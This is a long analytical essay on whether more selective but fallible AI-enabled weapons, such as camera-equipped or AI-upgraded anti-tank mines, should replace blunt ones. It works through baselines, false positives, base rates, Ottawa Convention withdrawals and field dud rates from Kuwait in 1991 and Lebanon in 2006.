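# Should a more discriminating but imperfect AI replace a blunter tool?

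## The argument for replacing a blunt tool and the terms it uses

Organisations that bring in an AI system often defend it on the grounds that it makes mistakes, but fewer than the device or rule it replaces. Armies, banks and internet platforms can all argue this way, because they all already rely on blunt tools. A blunt tool is a device or rule that acts on everything meeting a crude trigger, such as weight on a plate or a word on a list. The replacement is the more selective but still fallible system proposed in its place. The comparison is often sound, but it can leave out a good deal, above all what would have happened without the new system and whether people will use it where they would never have used the old one.

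Land mines are the best-known example. In July 2015 over a thousand scientists and technology figures released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that identify and attack targets without waiting for a human decision. In *Robot Weapons*, an opinion piece for The New York Times, Jerry Kaplan (2015) objected that the ban would also cover weapons better than the ones armies already have. Kaplan, who taught the ethics of AI at Stanford, began with the ordinary mine, which goes off under anyone who steps on it and often stays live long after the fighting. He suggested adding a cheap camera and other sensors, running AI simpler than a smartphone's, so that the mine could distinguish adults from children and animals, check for a uniform or a weapon, or go off only under military vehicles.

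Kaplan's conclusion was narrower than the example suggests. He opposed a ban but did not urge armies to buy the mine. He wanted international weapons standards, mandatory testing and controls after deployment, and he granted that someone would have to show that such weapons were effective and fully controllable.

The term "land mine" covers two different weapons. An anti-personnel mine, in the treaty definition that Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* reproduces, is one designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". It is usually a small charge that a footstep sets off. An anti-vehicle mine is larger and commonly needs a load of more than a hundred kilograms, so most people can walk over it unharmed, while a car, a bus or a tank detonates it. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. A cluster munition is a bomb,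 rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode or self-destruct as designed are called duds. They may still be dangerous, so a dud left in a field is in effect an unintended mine.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, called Kaplan's example irresponsible in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015), a reply that The New York Times printed in part as a letter. He pointed out that most mines lie under the soil, where dirt would cover the camera. He was more concerned about the campaign against mines and cluster bombs. With 161 countries signed up to the Ottawa treaty, he argued, the illusion that computers could make an indiscriminate weapon acceptable would be a major setback. Both objections are consistent with the view that a mine able to spare children would be better than one that cannot.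 Wallach doubted that the mine would work, and he feared that its promise would bring back a weapon most countries had given up.

The dirt objection is strong against a buried mine with a lens and weaker against one that lies on the surface or relies on other sensors. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2015, but that doesn't help a lens covered by soil. Wallach also wrote, more broadly, that listing situations in which a machine would do better than a soldier is piecemeal and misses arms races, diluted responsibility and leaders who find it easier to start wars. He argued that one war started by a robot by accident would wipe out all the gains.

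Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, gave a widely quoted version of the argument at Pepperdine University on 1 October 2024. Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* reported that he challenged people who say a robot should never decide who lives and dies, asking what moral high ground there was in a land mine that goes off under a school bus as readily as under a Russian tank. He also argued that a country that refuses weapons able to get through jamming must use larger bombs and do more collateral damage. An Anduril spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide*, later said Luckey had not meant that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own.

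Luckey (2025) repeated the example of the bus and the armor in a TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, and sensibly advised judging such weapons "problem by problem" instead of ruling out a whole category. A month later, in CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, he said the choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons" and denied that going unarmed was an option. By December 2025 he had dropped the mine from his argument. Thubron, in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, quotes him telling Fox News that there is no moral high ground in "using inferior technology".

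Luckey's bus example involves a different weapon from Kaplan's child example. A mine that a bus sets off is an anti-vehicle mine, which the Ottawa Convention does not cover and which armies that have renounced anti-personnel mines can still lay. It is also a common precedent in the philosophical debate on autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow told Ethics & International Affairs that people who want to play down the novelty of these weapons point to the modern anti-tank mine. Much of Wallach's objection therefore does not apply to Luckey's version, and its targets are large and easier for sensors to recognise. It is the stronger case for a selective mine, but it lends little support to the mine on a footpath.

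### The argument in premises

Without the mines and the school bus, the argument runs as follows. Beside each premise stands the step of the decision that tests it.

1. People use the blunt tool now, and it does harm. The test is to identify what the new tool would really replace.
2. The replacement errs less. The test is to measure its errors in actual use, then to count the people it wrongly hits and look at where its operators have set it to act.
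3. It will take the blunt tool's place one for one. The test is to estimate how much more people will use a better tool.
4. Nothing better is available. The test is to decide whether "better than the old tool" is good enough, given the other options.

Therefore, deploy it. How to do so, and when to stop, is a matter for the switch itself.

ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports the latest count from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Mines and leftover ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, as people went home after the fall of the Assad government and encountered explosives already in the ground. Laying camera mines now would not remove those explosives. A camera mine prevents harm only where an army would otherwise have laid an ordinary mine, and we can't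 tell from casualty totals how often that happens.

The argument usually assumes, without saying so, that each new weapon replaces one old one. Kaplan compared one mine with another. Luckey's TED talk gives more reason to question the assumption, because he also advertises software for deploying "millions of weapons" and calls for producing them at scale. If a new mine harms the wrong person half as often as the old one, but armies lay three times as many in similar places, the number of victims rises by half.

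Whether there is a better option than either a smart or a dumb weapon depends on the war. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that mines are ineffective in modern warfare. Iraq planted nearly 9 million of them in 1991, and modern equipment breached the minefields in hours. If that is typical, an army loses little by laying no mines, and Luckey's choice between smart and dumb weapons leaves out the best option. But it may not be typical, since Russian minefields did a great deal to slow Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Another option is a charge that a watching soldier sets off. Luckey argues against remote control in general because there are too few people for one operator per weapon and an enemy need only jam the link. His argument is fair for a long front under heavy jamming but poor for a guarded perimeter.

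Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if doing less harm than the old tool is enough to justify the new one. This assumption is the relative standard, the rule that an organisation may deploy a system if it does better than what it replaces. Someone who thinks a weapon that kills any children by mistake is unacceptable can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

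### Errors, base rates and thresholds

"Errs less" is ambiguous because a tool can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it acts on someone or something that is not a proper target, and a false negative occurs when it fails to act on a proper target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 burnt meals and 10 fires produce smoke in a block of flats in one year. The old smoke alarm sounds every time, so it catches all ten fires but produces 1,000 false positives. A newer alarm sounds for nine of the fires and only 50 of the burnt meals, so it has 50 false positives and one false negative. Residents evacuate needlessly far less often, but one household sleeps through a fire. The new alarm makes 51 errors in total and the old one makes 1,000, but few residents would consider a false alarm and a missed fire equally bad.

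The base rate is the share of proper targets among everything the tool examines, here 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. For a given detector, it determines what share of alarms are false. The new model stays quiet for 95% of burnt meals, but 50 of its 59 alarms are still false, about 85%. In a workshop where half of 1,000 smoky occasions are real fires, the same model sounds 475 times, and only 25 of those alarms are false, about 5%. A salesman who quoted the workshop's 5% to the residents would mislead them, even if he had measured it correctly.

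Most AI systems give each case a score and act when it exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the new alarm's threshold enough to catch the tenth fire may make it sound for 200 burnt meals instead of 50. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fires. A single quoted error rate therefore describes the system at only one threshold, which the owner can change the day after buying it.

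The baseline is what would happen if nobody deployed the replacement. In a block where the old alarms work, the baseline is ten warnings and 1,000 false alarms a year. If the residents have taken the batteries out because they were tired of the noise, the baseline is no warnings and no false alarms, and the new model adds nine warnings and 50 false alarms a year. It may well still be worth having, but it doesn't cut false alarms by 95% in that building.

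A mine makes a false positive when it explodes under a farmer or a child, and a false negative when a soldier walks past without setting it off. Defenders of selective weapons tend to discuss one kind of error at a time. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Luckey said that a Chinese destroyer's heat, outline, electronic emissions and wake make it impossible to mistake for a fishing boat, and that he would bet his life on every detection. His claim concerns false positives, not how many destroyers the system would miss. A destroyer is also about as easy to recognise as any target in war, and an adult carrying a spade at dusk is much harder. In the same interview, Luckey advised people to take what he says with "a pound of salt", since he makes money selling the weapons.

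### Three ways of being blunt

A tool can be blunt because it doesn't distinguish between targets at all. A pressure mine responds to weight, which doesn't indicate whether the person stepping on it is a soldier. Among the people who step on it, the mine has no false negatives, and every civilian is a false positive.

A tool can also be blunt because it stays dangerous after its purpose has ended. Weapon contamination in Cambodia dates back to the 1970s, according to the ICRC, and in Laos munitions from wars over half a century ago still endanger civilians. Once the army has gone, the base rate of proper targets on the path is zero, so every explosion is a false positive, however good the sensor.

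A rule can also be blunt because it is too broad. A filter that blocks every web page containing the word "breast" blocks advice on cancer screening as well as pornography. A bank that holds every card payment over £1,000 will hold a thief's payment for a laptop, but also a customer's payment for a family holiday, and it will miss a thief who spends £950. Unlike the mine's pressure plate, these triggers are related to the target, but only loosely, so they stop some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

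A weapon can be blunt in several ways. The ICRC's legal adviser Fahad Ahmed says there is no "safe" anti-personnel mine, because the victim sets it off, whoever that is, and because the hazard lasts for generations. A cluster munition has the same two faults, since its bomblets fall on everyone in the area and those that fail to explode stay behind.

Replacements usually fix one of these problems. Kaplan's camera addresses selection. Suppose it misjudges only one passer-by in a hundred, independently each time. If the mine stays live on a path that villagers use after the war, the chance that it has gone off by the hundredth walker is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. By the three-hundredth it is about 95%. An ordinary mine would have gone off under the first walker, so the camera delays the explosion. How much that delay helps depends on whether someone clears the path or the mine shuts itself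 down before it explodes. Kaplan lists time limits and stop commands among the things AI weapons could offer, but a designer has to add them separately.

The non-persistent mine, often sold as "smart", is designed to destroy or deactivate itself after a set time. This addresses the danger that mines pose after a war, apart from duds, but while the mine is active it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. A more reliable bomblet likewise leaves fewer duds but is no more selective when it lands.

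Software can replace one kind of bluntness with another. Suppose a bank has a £1,000 limit that is too broad but holds up only one payment at a time. Replacing the limit with a learned fraud score makes the rule narrower. But if the bank then freezes the whole account whenever the score is high, and nobody reviews the freeze for a month, the harm outlasts its purpose.

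## Identifying what the new tool would replace

An organisation comparing a new tool with an old one should write down the baseline before anyone runs a test. A sentence or two is enough to say who would act, with what and where, if the new tool never arrived. Because the baseline is a forecast of what people would do, the device most similar to the new one may be the wrong choice. For example, readers naturally compare Kaplan's camera mine with an ordinary mine, whether or not the army would have laid one.

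Identifying the old tool before testing also makes it harder for someone who wants the purchase to wait for the results and then pick whichever old tool makes the new one look best.

### Six candidates for the baseline

- The tool in use now. A bank that holds every payment over £1,000 today will probably still do so next year, and its own logs give the number of payments it held and how many of them were fraudulent.
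- A tool the organisation owns but doesn't use. Suppose a forum's moderators switched off their word filter two years ago because it blocked too much. A new classifier that blocks a tenth as many harmless posts as the filter did will still block more than the forum blocks today.
- A tool the law forbids. It is the baseline only if someone would break the law.
- Human judgment, such as a sentry, a fraud analyst or a moderator reading posts. People make mistakes too, but they get through fewer cases in a day, so a fair comparison counts their errors on the cases they would actually reach.
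- No tool at all. The thief gets the laptop, and no innocent customer loses access to an account.
- The best available alternative. Strictly, this is an option and not a forecast, because the organisation may never have considered it. A buyer needs it alongside the baseline, since a tool can improve on what would otherwise happen and still be a poor choice.

The same weapon can look good compared with some alternatives and bad compared with others. An example with invented figures covers a year of war in a border valley with a village. Whatever the army does, its own weapons hurt some villagers, and raiders who get through hurt others.

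| What the army does | Villagers hurt by its weapons | Villagers hurt by raiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays pressure mines | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Lays camera mines | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sends patrols | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Watches the paths and fires charges by hand | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the army would otherwise lay pressure mines, camera mines cut the total from 22 to 7. If the army has no plans to use its stored pressure mines, or a treaty forbids them, it would otherwise send patrols or do nothing, and camera mines make things slightly worse. Camera mines hurt four villagers in every comparison, so a better test of them would not settle whether to use them.

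Doing nothing is not always the safest choice, though. With three times as many raids, the totals would be 26 for pressure mines, 15 for doing nothing, 14 for patrols, 13 for camera mines and 10 for watched charges. Only watched charges, which a soldier triggers, would do better than camera mines, so the decision would depend on whether the army has enough soldiers to watch the paths.

### A baseline that is lawful and in use

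The Panzerabwehrrichtmine (PARM) is a German anti-tank mine from the Cold War. In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, Sauer (2024) uses it to argue that AI would improve this kind of weapon. Frank Sauer, who heads research at an institute of the Bundeswehr University Munich, had previously argued that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

The PARM is an anti-tank mine that soldiers hide on a tripod beside a road, where it fires an armour-piercing warhead into the flank of a passing tank. Its trigger is a thin fibre-optic cable. The mine measures how much light comes through the cable, and pressure on the cable changes the amount. A car can drive over the cable without setting off the mine, but a tank squeezes it hard enough to do so, and tank tracks tend to destroy the cable, which also sets off the mine. The mine switches itself off after a set time, but soldiers can't switch it off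 remotely.

The cable senses pressure at one spot, which is a fairly good but imperfect sign of a tank. Sauer's example of a false positive is a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre, which could press on one point of the cable as hard as a tank.

He then imagined a PARM with AI. An encrypted radio network would let soldiers turn it on and off remotely. It would keep the cable and add three checks, here set for the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank that Russia uses:

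1. Shape. A heat-sensitive camera and a trained model check the vehicle's size and outline, and whether it has tracks and a turret.
2. Heat. The system compares the vehicle's heat and exhaust with those of a T-72.
3. Sound. An acoustic sensor checks whether it sounds like one.

The mine would fire only if all three checks matched and the cable also registered the weight of a tank.

Because every check must agree, the new mine can fire only at vehicles that would also have set off the old one, however badly the model performs. Most AI systems lack this advantage. The pebble truck might still be hit if the camera, the heat sensor and the microphone all failed together, but the old mine would have fired at it too. A buyer can therefore tell which mine is safer for civilians without trusting a laboratory error rate.

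That guarantee holds only under three conditions. First, the mine must still require the cable to fire. Sauer warns that an enemy might trick a mine that relies on computer vision alone into firing at a minivan. Second, the mine must stay live no longer than the old one. If the designers replace the timer with the remote switch and the radio link fails, the mine could remain dangerous after the old one would have shut down. Sauer asks whether a mine that loses its link should disable itself. To keep the guarantee, it should do so by the time the old timer would have run out. Third, armies must put the new mines where they would have put the old ones, in similar numbers.

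The new mine would have more false negatives. Since 2024 Russian crews have driven some tanks into battle under large sheet-metal shells. Ukrainians call these turtle tanks, and a mine that fires only when it detects a turret might miss them. Its owners could loosen the shape check, and as long as the cable also had to be triggered, the mine would be no more dangerous to civilian vehicles than the old PARM.

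The evidence for this baseline is also solid. The Ottawa Convention doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, Germany has sent PARMs to Ukraine, and European armies are planning for more such weapons. On 13 October 2026, the Latvian Ministry of Defence announced in *Valdība apstiprina jaunas prettanku mīnu ražotnes izveidi Latvijā* that the cabinet had approved a new anti-tank mine factory to supply Latvia's forces, with much of its output meant for export. Sauer traces the renewed interest to Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which ran into Russian anti-tank mines, in some places stacked on top of each other.

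Sauer calls more autonomy "straightforwardly better" here, but only for what he calls a niche case. The mine stays where soldiers put it, and its targets are military by their nature. It already selects and attacks targets without a person, so adding AI takes no decision away from anyone. A drone that roams in search of tanks with the same camera is different because it moves and may replace a pilot's judgment instead of a cable. Someone who thinks no machine should ever choose whom to kill can still object to the AI version, but the objection applies equally to the mine that armies have had since the 1980s, so it supports scrapping both rather than keeping the old one.

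### A baseline that the law removed

The Ottawa Convention changed the comparison for anti-personnel mines. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use or make them, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Members also may not buy, stockpile or transfer the mines, or enter reservations to the treaty. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land.

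Adding a camera doesn't exempt a mine from the treaty, because the definition depends on whether a person sets it off, and a soldier whom the camera recognises still does. A timer doesn't exempt it either. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the non-persistent mines in America's arsenal as still banned under the treaty, which the United States never joined. The PARM is compatible with the treaty because a vehicle sets it off, though Sauer credits its automatic shutdown.

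For a treaty member, the alternative to a smarter anti-personnel mine was no mine. Canada destroyed its 92,551 anti-personnel mines in 1997. If someone had later offered the Canadian army a camera mine that misjudged only one villager in a hundred, the error rate would have been irrelevant, because without the new mine there would have been no mine on the path.

However, members kept artillery, anti-vehicle mines and soldiers with rifles to defend themselves, and these kill civilians too. A supporter of the camera mine could fairly argue that it would replace some shelling. That might be right, but showing it would require evidence of how many shells the army would otherwise fire at that spot and how many villagers they would hit, which the record of pressure mines doesn't provide.

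The ban on anti-personnel mines constrained states in practice. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of states with land contaminated by these mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. For years, even the large powers outside the treaty mostly avoided using the mines.

### A baseline that came back

Five members then left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. They had given the required six months' notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and all cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined in the same period, and ABC News puts the membership at 162.

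A baseline that depends on a treaty can therefore become outdated with six months' notice. For example, "no mines" was the correct baseline for Finland in 2024, but it had to be checked again two years later.

Ukraine's case is harder to classify. In July 2025 it told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a country leave in the middle of a war. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the campaign against mines, called the move unlawful, and the members rejected it at their December meeting in Geneva. The 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines anyway. Since a baseline is what would actually happen, the right one for estimating casualties is an old-fashioned mine, even though the treaty forbids it. Using that baseline doesn't make a new mine lawful. It also has the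 uncomfortable effect of letting an army that already breaks the rule claim credit for switching to a more careful weapon, which an army that obeys the rule can't do.

Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty that bans most cluster weapons, took effect on 6 March 2025. It was the first country to leave. Lithuania had reported no stock of cluster munitions as a member, so any cluster shells it bought would replace ordinary shells with a single warhead. A buyer in that position should compare "low-dud" cluster shells with ordinary shells, not only with older cluster shells. Suppose a cluster shell carries 88 bomblets and engineers cut the share that fail from 14% to 2%. It then leaves about two duds instead of twelve. An ordinary shell can leave only one. Even if gunners need five ordinary shells to do the work of one cluster shell, and one in twenty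 fails, those five leave an average of a quarter of a dud. By this count, the improved cluster shell leaves far fewer duds than the old one but about seven times as many as the ordinary shells it would replace.

### What Finland is ordering

Finland is the best place to check whether withdrawal leads to smarter mines, because its army has described what it wants. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports plans for a tender soon, contracts by the end of 2027, production in Finland by 2028 and full delivery in the 2030s. Finland destroyed more than a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012, so the order would roughly replace the old stock. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) also covers Poland's plans and puts the two countries' intended production in the millions.

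In Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, describes two kinds of mine. One is a tube mine with a tripwire that soldiers fix above the ground, for instance to a tree. The other is a pressure mine that lies on or under the ground. Mikkonen says that Finland had mines like these before it gave them up, and that the old stock mostly followed a 1960s pattern. Neither account of the plan mentions a camera, remote control or a self-destruct mechanism.

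Finland is bringing back the blunt tool itself, although the tender isn't out yet and the army could still ask for a more sophisticated mine. The budget makes that less likely, since a million mines for €100 million comes to €100 each. Mikkonen also says that mines keep for more than 50 years in storage, which suits a simple mechanical fuse much better than electronics, although a maker can fit a battery that stays inert until a soldier arms the mine.

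Finland does not plan to lay any of the mines in peacetime. Mikkonen says the army will know where its mines are after a war and will be able to clear them. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026), Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence is unconvinced and sees serious risks for civilians. Finland's past supports some of that worry. Most of the country's mine accidents happened in Lapland after the Second World War, where retreating German troops had laid many mines. Good Finnish maps would not have helped with those, but good maps do help with a defender's own minefields, provided that the records survive the fighting and shelling doesn't move the mines.

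Campaigners against the new purchases often cite the worldwide casualty count, which needs to be interpreted carefully. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines to the 2025 toll of 6,929 casualties, the highest since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) counts at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. The remaining 44 people are in neither group, presumably because nobody recorded whether they survived. ABC News reports that about half of the civilian casualties were children.

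Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country for the third year running, and almost two-thirds of its townships have some contamination. Myanmar and Syria, which had 1,602, account for half the world total. In Myanmar both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines, while in Syria the danger is left over from the war. Landmine Monitor 2026 also lists new use by armed groups in twelve countries, from Colombia to Togo. Few of these users are likely to buy a mine with a trained vision model. The figures are strong evidence of what mines do to civilians where armies lay them and nobody clears them, but very weak evidence of how many people the mines in a Finnish warehouse will harm, or how many a better mine would save.

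### The European case for smart mines

Anders Puck Nielsen, a military analyst based in Denmark, has argued for a better landmine in Europe. Mackell describes his argument in order to attack it in *Smart Landmines are Dumb as Hell*, a reply written for the World Federalist Movement. Nielsen argues that Russia uses mines while its neighbours could not, and that it is immoral to send soldiers to fight without the weapons they need. He grants that mines have hurt many civilians after wars, but he thinks engineers can solve that. A mine that needs a battery goes inert when the battery runs out, after a day or a week, and drones could lay it as the front moves.

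Austin Mackell answers that every safety mechanism fails sometimes. Fire might set off a mine with a flat battery. Damage might disconnect a battery before it runs down, and someone digging might reconnect it. Criminals could also reuse the explosive. Mackell adds that if armies lay enough of the new mines, the greater number can offset the lower risk of each one.

The strength of that last argument depends on when the harm occurs. If one battery mine in a hundred fails to go inert, an army would have to lay a hundred times as many to leave as many live mines behind as an ordinary minefield does, so Nielsen's design is still much safer after the war. While the batteries last, though, the mine is as blunt as a 1960s model, and laying twice as many in the same sort of places would harm about twice as many of the wrong people. An inert mine also looks the same as a live one, so farmers can't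 use the field until someone has checked it.

Neither writer deals with the order of the decisions, which matters more than the battery. If a government is deciding whether to leave the treaty and buy smart mines, the baseline is having no anti-personnel mines, and smart mines would add danger. If it has already left and is about to order tripwires and pressure plates, those are the baseline, and Nielsen's mine is an improvement for anyone who walks there later. A minister who uses the second comparison to justify the first decision is crediting smart mines with preventing harm from weapons that the country would own only if it left.

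If the comparison is with having no anti-personnel mines, Nielsen needs evidence that these mines save defenders' lives or hold ground, and there is some. Mikkonen says one reason Finland left the treaty was what the Ukrainians told it about mine types and their effects on the fighting. Armies also use small mines to stop enemy engineers from lifting anti-tank mines by hand. But the best-known example, the 2023 counteroffensive, is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sauer gives the crucial role to anti-tank mines, which Finland could lay even while it belonged to the treaty.

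### Four questions to answer in writing

For three mines, this section describes who would use the old tool, where and how often, and what the evidence is, as of December 2026.

| | AI version of the PARM | Camera mine for a treaty member | Camera mine for Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would use the old tool? | Armies that already hold anti-tank mines | Nobody | The Finnish army |
| Where? | On routes that tanks are likely to take | Nowhere | Probably near the 1,340 km border with Russia |
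| How often? | In war, regularly | Never, while the country stays in the treaty | Never in peacetime, unknown in war |
| What is the evidence? | Use in Ukraine, new factories | Destroyed stocks, the treaty's terms | A planned tender and a budget, but no signed contract |

The evidence needs the closest checking, because the people who answer the other three questions often want the purchase. Logs of past use are the best evidence, followed by orders, budgets and training manuals, and then by speeches about what the enemy might do. A bank can usually fill in the whole column from its own records in an afternoon, but an army planning for a war that hasn't started can only answer "how often" with a range. It should carry that range through the rest of the calculation instead of picking the middle.

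What the new tool would replace also depends on when it arrives. Finland had about a million mines in 2012, none for most of the following decade, and the right to own them again from January 2026. It still has hardly any way to get them before 2028, since most of its usual suppliers belong to the treaty and can't make them. A camera mine delivered next spring would have almost no existing mines to replace. By the mid-2030s, if the order goes through, it could replace a million mines triggered by tripwires and pressure plates.

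## Testing whether the claimed error rate holds in the field

Kaplan's camera mine was only a proposal, so it has no record in war. But armies have bought munitions with simpler safety features because of impressive test results, and people have later counted what remained in the fields. Those munitions relied mostly on timers and backup fuses, not AI, and their typical error is failing to explode.

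Makers usually quote an error rate from tests. Estimating the rate in the field requires knowing how many units soldiers used, how many failed, and whether the maker's definition of failure covers everything that can hurt a passer-by. Wartime records of this are poor, so even the best field estimates are rough, but they have been good enough to show that some test rates were far too low.

### Self-destructing mines in Kuwait, 1991

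American forces used about 118,000 land mines in the 1991 Gulf War, all of them non-persistent. Aircraft dropped nearly all of them in Gator bombs, which scatter a mixture of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. Marine artillery fired the rest. Each mine had a timer set to destroy it after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if the timer failed, the battery was supposed to run down within 120 days.

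According to *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon put the reliability of the mines' self-destruct feature at 99.99%. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none was still live afterwards. At 99.99% reliability, about 12 of the mines used in the war should have failed to self-destruct.

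Kuwait hired contractors to clear the battlefield's seven sectors. An American firm, Conventional Munitions Systems, cleared the sector around Al Jaber airbase and reported 1,977 dud American mines there. It employed more than 500 people, about 150 of them retired US military bomb disposal specialists. Kuwait paid by the area cleared, so the firm gained nothing by inflating its count.

The Pentagon called the data questionable. The firm had reported 746 duds of the RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery, but the Pentagon said its forces had fired only 432. GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no alternative figures. The Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance work in 1992 and thought the firm's training, methods and records thorough. The Army had also used the firm's counts in a study of clean-up costs, and the Pentagon had used the results in a report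 to Congress. These are good reasons to trust the firm, but they don't explain how 432 mines could leave 746 duds. Either the firm misidentified many of the duds or American forces fired more mines than they recorded.

Leaving that mine out is the simplest way to handle the dispute. The other 1,231 duds are about 1% of the 118,000 mines, a hundred times the claimed rate. The same records can be broken down by type.

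| Mine | Used in the whole war | Duds reported in one sector | Duds as a share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAM (anti-tank, artillery) | 432 | 746 | Impossible |
| ADAM (anti-personnel, artillery) | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| Gator anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |

The 43% figure for ADAM also looks suspicious, since it is far above the failure rates in the Army's later mine tests. Excluding both artillery mines leaves the Gators, with 1,046 duds out of 116,770 mines, or 0.9%. The anti-personnel Gators turned up as duds about 13 times as often as the anti-tank ones, and anti-personnel mines are the more dangerous type for people on foot.

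The 99.99% figure is too high even if the records undercount the mines dropped. An Army report says the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting them, so it probably dropped more mines than the records show. But the United States had only about 694,000 Gator mines worldwide in 1990. If it had dropped all of them, a failure rate of 0.01% would have left about 69 duds.

Duds that never armed are a more serious difficulty. As a scatterable mine arms, it tests its own circuits, and the 0.5% or so that fail blow themselves up at once. But some mines never arm and stay on the ground as duds, as 24 of 564 did in a later test of the Volcano, another self-destructing system. Among the mines that survived landing in Gator tests, 97% of the anti-tank mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines armed. At those rates, roughly 4,000 of the mines dropped in the war would never have armed.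 Even if several hundred of them blew themselves up, the rest would be more than enough to account for every Gator dud in the sector. The Pentagon claimed that no live mines remained, while the contractor counted everything it found. That difference may explain some of the hundredfold gap, perhaps most of it.

An unarmed mine is less dangerous than a live one, but it isn't harmless. In testing, one anti-tank mine did not explode when the testers triggered it but did activate when someone picked it up and shook it. Former employees of the contractor believed they had seen Gator duds explode in Kuwait more than a year after the war without being touched, and suspected the desert heat was the cause. In its 1998 field manual, the Army told soldiers that 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, and to treat any that remain as unexploded ordnance. That failure rate is 200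 to 500 times what the 99.99% figure implied.

The proving ground tests also left out many of the conditions mines encounter in war. According to field manuals, self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, hillsides, vegetation and snow. Between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. In Kuwait, blowing sand buried mines that had landed on the surface, so the contractor may have missed some. The contractor's count covered only one sector of Kuwait and none of Iraq, whereas the 118,000 mines were the total for the whole war. The 1% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of all duds, armed or not.

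An army choosing between Gators and ordinary hand-laid mines could have underestimated the Gators' dud rate by a factor of a hundred and still made the right choice for people returning after the war. If the alternative is no mines, the error matters much more, because farmers can go back without a clearance team if there are a dozen duds in the whole country, but not if there are a thousand in one sector.

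### The M85 in southern Lebanon, 2006

The M85 is a cluster bomblet that Israel Military Industries designed to fix the high failure rates of older American ones. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them above the target. The shell's spin arms each bomblet, and a striker sets it off when it hits the ground. If the striker fails, a slow-burning delay, lit when the bomblet arms, should set it off about 15 seconds later.

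In 2007 many governments considered the M85 the best bomblet of its kind, and several said fewer than 1% failed. British forces fired 102,802 in Iraq in 2003 on the assumption that 0.74% would fail, which would have left about 760 duds. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) quotes a bomb disposal expert who worked there and usually found two or three duds per shell, sometimes four. At that rate, there would have been between 4,000 and 8,000 duds. King is a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing charity.

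Norway tested its own M85s in 2006. Gunners fired 192 shells, with 9,408 bomblets, at a flat gravel field where sensors recorded each explosion. The test left 104 duds, or 1.11%. The rate was 0.92% with the weaker of two propellant charges and 1.47% with the stronger one, which spins the shell faster and so puts more strain on the bomblets as they leave it.

Israel had not released records of what it fired into Lebanon, so King and colleagues estimated the number of shells from the empty casings and base parts left on the ground. They multiplied this by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. A clearance team then searched for duds on the surface and down to 20 centimetres. The researchers added duds that Lebanese soldiers had already removed, but only where they could establish the positions.

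Three sites had good enough data for a firm estimate. The team found 19 duds from at most four shells at one, 17 from three shells at another and six from a single shell at the third. The site rates ranged from just under 10% to about 12%, and the combined rate was 10.7%, or 42 duds from 392 bomblets. These rates exclude shells that opened too low or not at all. Three such shells at the third site left another 43 duds, and including them would raise that site's rate to 25%.

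The main weakness is how the researchers learned of sites. Clearance groups reported only places where they had found duds, so a shell that worked perfectly would never have entered the study. If 1% of bomblets really failed, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and a study of only the remaining shells would find a failure rate of about 2.6%. This bias could therefore more than double a 1% rate, but it couldn't raise it to 10%.

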